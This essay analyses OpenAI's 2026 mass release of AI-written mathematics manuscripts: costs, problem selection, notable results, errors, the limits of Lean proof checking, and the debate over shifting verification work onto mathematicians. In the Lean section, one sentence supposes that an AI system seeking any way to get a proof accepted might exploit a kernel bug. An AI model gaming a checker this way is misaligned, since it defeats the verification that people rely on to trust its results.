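OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. There were nearly eleven attempts for each result. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, the total per result was about 32 hours, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for an open problem.

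The day after the release, the critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate" (Marcus, 2026). This is the weakest of his several complaints about missing information, because the number of problems posed gives at least an overall rate. OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when it published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, then admitted that the company had tried other major problems without success, but Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many.

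The August release, however, gave more detail about each result. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and every solution came with a Lean proof and the model's account of its thinking. In October, only ten of the 372 results came with a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Open problems as a ready-made standard

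An open problem supplies a research direction, and other people's failure to solve it is some evidence that it is difficult, so whoever sets the agent to work has to decide very little. OpenAI's model only had to answer the question it was given. Willison contrasts this with an Anthropic project from the same summer, in which Claude looked for weaknesses in cryptography at a cost of $100,000. There was no list of undiscovered weaknesses to give Claude, so the people running the project wrote the standard into the prompt, telling it that "we want proper research to find genuinely hard findings" and that they did not want easy ones. Claude had to judge for itself what would count as hard.

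For the August release, OpenAI chose problems on whose main result no one had made progress for at least ten years. It did not explain in its October announcement how it chose the 4,000 problems. The selection matters because posing easier problems raises the success rate. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, about five times as high.

As with many of the Erdős problems, a problem may have stayed open only because few people worked on it. One commenter in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* jokes that an AI result in somebody else's field looks like the end of mathematics, while a result in your own field means that an AI has beaten Dan, the only person who seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

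Plenty of the October problems had more than a Dan. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, lists five results in percolation theory, the study of how connected paths form in random networks, on problems he had put great effort into in the 1990s and early 2000s without solving them. (He also describes every manuscript as the solution of a famous problem, which is too generous, since more than a third of the 372 problems are not fully solved.)

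Leech and colleagues found that the model had apparently solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems in a ranking made by AI systems. Even if it tried all 500, it solved 18% of them, about three times the overall rate of full solutions. So prominence does not seem to have made a problem harder for the model. Famous problems may have a larger literature to draw on, or OpenAI may have spent more computing on them. The ranking may also not be very good.

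Anthropic's Alpöge informally tested whether others could have obtained the August results. He gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. As far as he could tell, the two models had found essentially the same argument in only one case. This makes those five findings less hard in one of the senses used here, because another company's model could have produced them at the time. But Alpöge knew which ten problems to try. Part of OpenAI's achievement was picking them out of thousands, which it did by running its model on many problems and seeing what worked.

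### How many of the results are major

Leech and colleagues judge that at least three of the results are of the highest theoretical interest, comparable to work that wins a Fields Medal. They also find that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) refute a conjecture with a counterexample, which is often easier than proving a general statement.

One of the largest results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin region along the edges of the strip, which narrows further up. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros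 in a quarter of the strip.

The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, this bound is about 10^14, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis gives about 10^8. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The manuscript's originality is less clear. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and one commentator saw little new in it. Its bound for the zeta function was out of date within seven weeks, when Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The manuscript also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family that the hypothesis alone does not cover.

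Other major results have no practical use. The model found a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits, breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The new running time is roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Even if the new method were otherwise as fast as an n log n method, it would save less than one part in a trillion of the running time for any number that fits in a computer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responds to critics who dwell on this by arguing that progress in mathematics reaches the rest of science and technology later, once people have understood the new ideas and found other uses for them.

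### One sign error, three withdrawals

According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI warned in its notes that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. The first error surfaced in less than a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others depended on the construction this argument was meant to support. OpenAI withdrew all three on October 7.

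By October 10, fourteen more proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 would be 2.4%, but the true share is probably higher, because four days is too little time for anyone to have read most of them.

The way the manuscripts build on each other is more worrying than the number of errors. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method to decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The model's 62-page manuscript extends this result to solutions in fractions, but its argument relies on two other manuscripts from the same release. If each of the three has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.95³, or about 86%. Human mathematicians also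 rely on each other's papers, but somebody has usually had time to read those papers first.

### What a Lean proof settles

A Lean proof removes this kind of doubt almost completely. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms, and it would reject a proof with a wrong sign. According to Lean's official reference manual, a successful check protects against problems including unfinished proofs, accidental bugs in proof-writing tools, and explicit use of "sorry", a command that lets an author leave a gap.

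Lean's check covers only the statement that somebody typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

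Nobody could then prove that statement, because it is false. A completed proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, but no evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. For example, the version of the Erdős–Turán conjecture in the previous section is easier to prove because it allows steps of zero.

Both points apply to the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that the company Axiom has formalised. It states that every group of a certain kind appears on a particular list. Stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. If one of those definitions were slightly wrong, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. Xena therefore regards the proof as by far the strongest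 evidence that the statement is right. But if a definition were loose enough to admit groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still be valid.

A short statement is much easier to trust. The statement of the zeta function theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which human experts have checked.

Some of OpenAI's Lean code does not prove the main theorem of the manuscript it accompanies. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. According to Xena, the code also leaves the main result unproved for about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with code. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved these results, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished.

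This partly explains why sources differ on how much of the release Lean has checked. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Xena puts the share of manuscripts with any Lean code, complete or not, at around 45%. Xena's count of 290, however, is only 40% of 722. The counts may come from different dates, or one may cover problems and the other manuscripts. Subtracting the 38 from Xena's 290 leaves about 252 theorems with code that at least states the main result.

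Readers also need to run the code. In the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the volunteers who maintain Lean's libraries ask whether the whole project compiles, whether that includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only the standard axioms, since an extra axiom could assume the result. Running the code can be difficult. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and could not vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

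Lean itself can have bugs. Its developers fixed one in the kernel in the summer of 2026, and an AI system looking for any way to get a proof accepted might find another. Xena doubts that any of OpenAI's proofs will fail these tests, but as of mid-November nobody had applied them systematically to the whole release.

No version of these tests would show whether anyone understands a proof. They also wouldn't show whether a theorem matters, so other people have tried to build scales for significance.

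### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the manuscripts with a Lean proof settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable gets one of k labels, and each rule links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, finding it is easy, because you can try each label for one variable and follow the rules from there.

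The puzzle becomes much harder if even the best assignment breaks a few rules. Khot conjectured that for every ε > 0, however small, there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

- those in which some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules
- those in which every assignment satisfies at most a share ε

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe no fast method exists for solving NP-hard problems.

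The Unique Games Conjecture became important because of what it implies. One example is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and similar limits hold for a large class of other problems. Researchers had been stating such theorems with the condition "assuming the Unique Games Conjecture", and they can now drop the condition without understanding the proof. Knowing that the conjecture is true therefore already counts as insight in the sense used here.

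Specialists learned much less from the proof itself, at least in the first days. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the manuscript reads like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It names earlier work without explaining why that work applies, even though known results seem to rule that out, and many of its citations are irrelevant.

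The main new idea Moshkovitz identified is a recursive code that the model invented. In proofs of this kind, researchers usually replace each label with a long string of bits, chosen so that a test can read a few of them and detect whether the string stands for a label. The test compares bits at positions that differ by a little random noise. A genuine string nearly always passes (completeness), and a string that is far from genuine often fails (soundness). The model's code is unlike the "long code" and "short code" that people had used before. Moshkovitz could not find a clear statement of its completeness and soundness in the manuscript, so she asked Astra, OpenAI's public model, which put one together from claims scattered throughout the text.

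She also noticed that the release proves the conjecture's main applications directly, without using the conjecture. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. The model had settled the question she had spent years on, but perhaps not in the way that would teach her field the most. She expects there to be "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

Some of the difficulty in reading the papers was avoidable. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a writer who found most or all of them hard to read, even for experts. A colleague of the writer asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games proof and got one, and the writer wonders why OpenAI had not done the same.

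Better prose helps only up to a point, though. One of the August results concerns games that two players play with the help of quantum physics. It states that if they play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning all of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and the model started where his paper stopped. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anybody would have thought of this approach. OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning didn't help, because the important step appears there as a leap of intuition.

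### The dispute over mass-produced mathematics

OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Aaronson writes that the company released the results on the group's recommendation, but OpenAI says only that it drew on the group's advice. The advisers had asked for prompts and costs. OpenAI published the prompts for ten results, fewer than 3% of the total, and gave the cost as an average number of hours on a commercial service, so Leech and colleagues can estimate it only to within a factor of ten.

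The missing prompts matter because a prompt can contain part of the solution. One that suggests a promising technique may supply the hardest part, while "Prove or disprove this conjecture" gives the model no help. OpenAI says that the theorem on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, so readers have more reason to want details about that result. Marcus argues that without a description of the procedure, nobody can tell whether the system is a step towards general intelligence or works only in subjects where a computer can check the answer. He is right that the release does not settle this. The missing details matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

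Critics of mass release are more concerned about the work it leaves to other people. Each of the 372 results took about three hours of computing. If a specialist needed one month to digest each one, digesting them all would take 31 years of work. Under arXiv's new cap, a single person would need 30 years to submit the manuscripts there. OpenAI posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Even before October, the investor Alexander Gerko said there were not enough mathematicians to process the results AI was already producing. Daniel Litt's nightmare, which he does not consider likely, is that mathematicians end up "playing the slot machine for theorems" and stop training young people, and the profession dies because nobody cares enough to continue.

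The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that anyone may solve an open problem, even a company that people hate. He asks readers to imagine G. H. Hardy telling the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan that nobody had asked him for his identities. Aaronson also thinks that a ban would be unenforceable once everyone has access to similar models, and that its supporters have not explained how it would serve anyone but mathematicians. He still wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

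Aaronson's argument is stronger on this point, since publishing a problem is about as close as mathematicians come to asking for a solution. The complaint about shifted work is harder to dismiss. Readers can ignore most unwanted papers, but someone working on a problem can't ignore an announced solution to it. If the manuscript has no Lean proof, they have to either check a long and badly written argument or continue with work that may already be redundant. OpenAI bears none of this burden. Requiring either a complete Lean proof or a readable exposition for every result would have removed much of it, but the release would have been smaller or later.

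After the release, some enthusiasts called for AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. Seven specialists who generally welcome AI and formalisation warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that a badly done effort would at best waste resources and would more probably do lasting damage.

### What OpenAI has promised mathematicians

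*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI's plans are consistent with that. It has set up procedures for revising and citing the manuscripts, keeps a public record of withdrawals and repairs, and says it will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. It also wants the collection to be hosted somewhere run by the mathematical community. It has promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. The manuscripts' citations and exposition were among the main things Moshkovitz criticised.

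OpenAI has also said that it will fund workshops, conferences and longer programmes on understanding major results by AI. This would pay for some of the work that critics accuse it of leaving to others, though the announcement gives no amount or dates. OpenAI also intends to release the model that wrote the manuscripts. Moshkovitz needed Astra's help to read one of them, so access to the model that wrote it may be as useful to specialists as the workshops.
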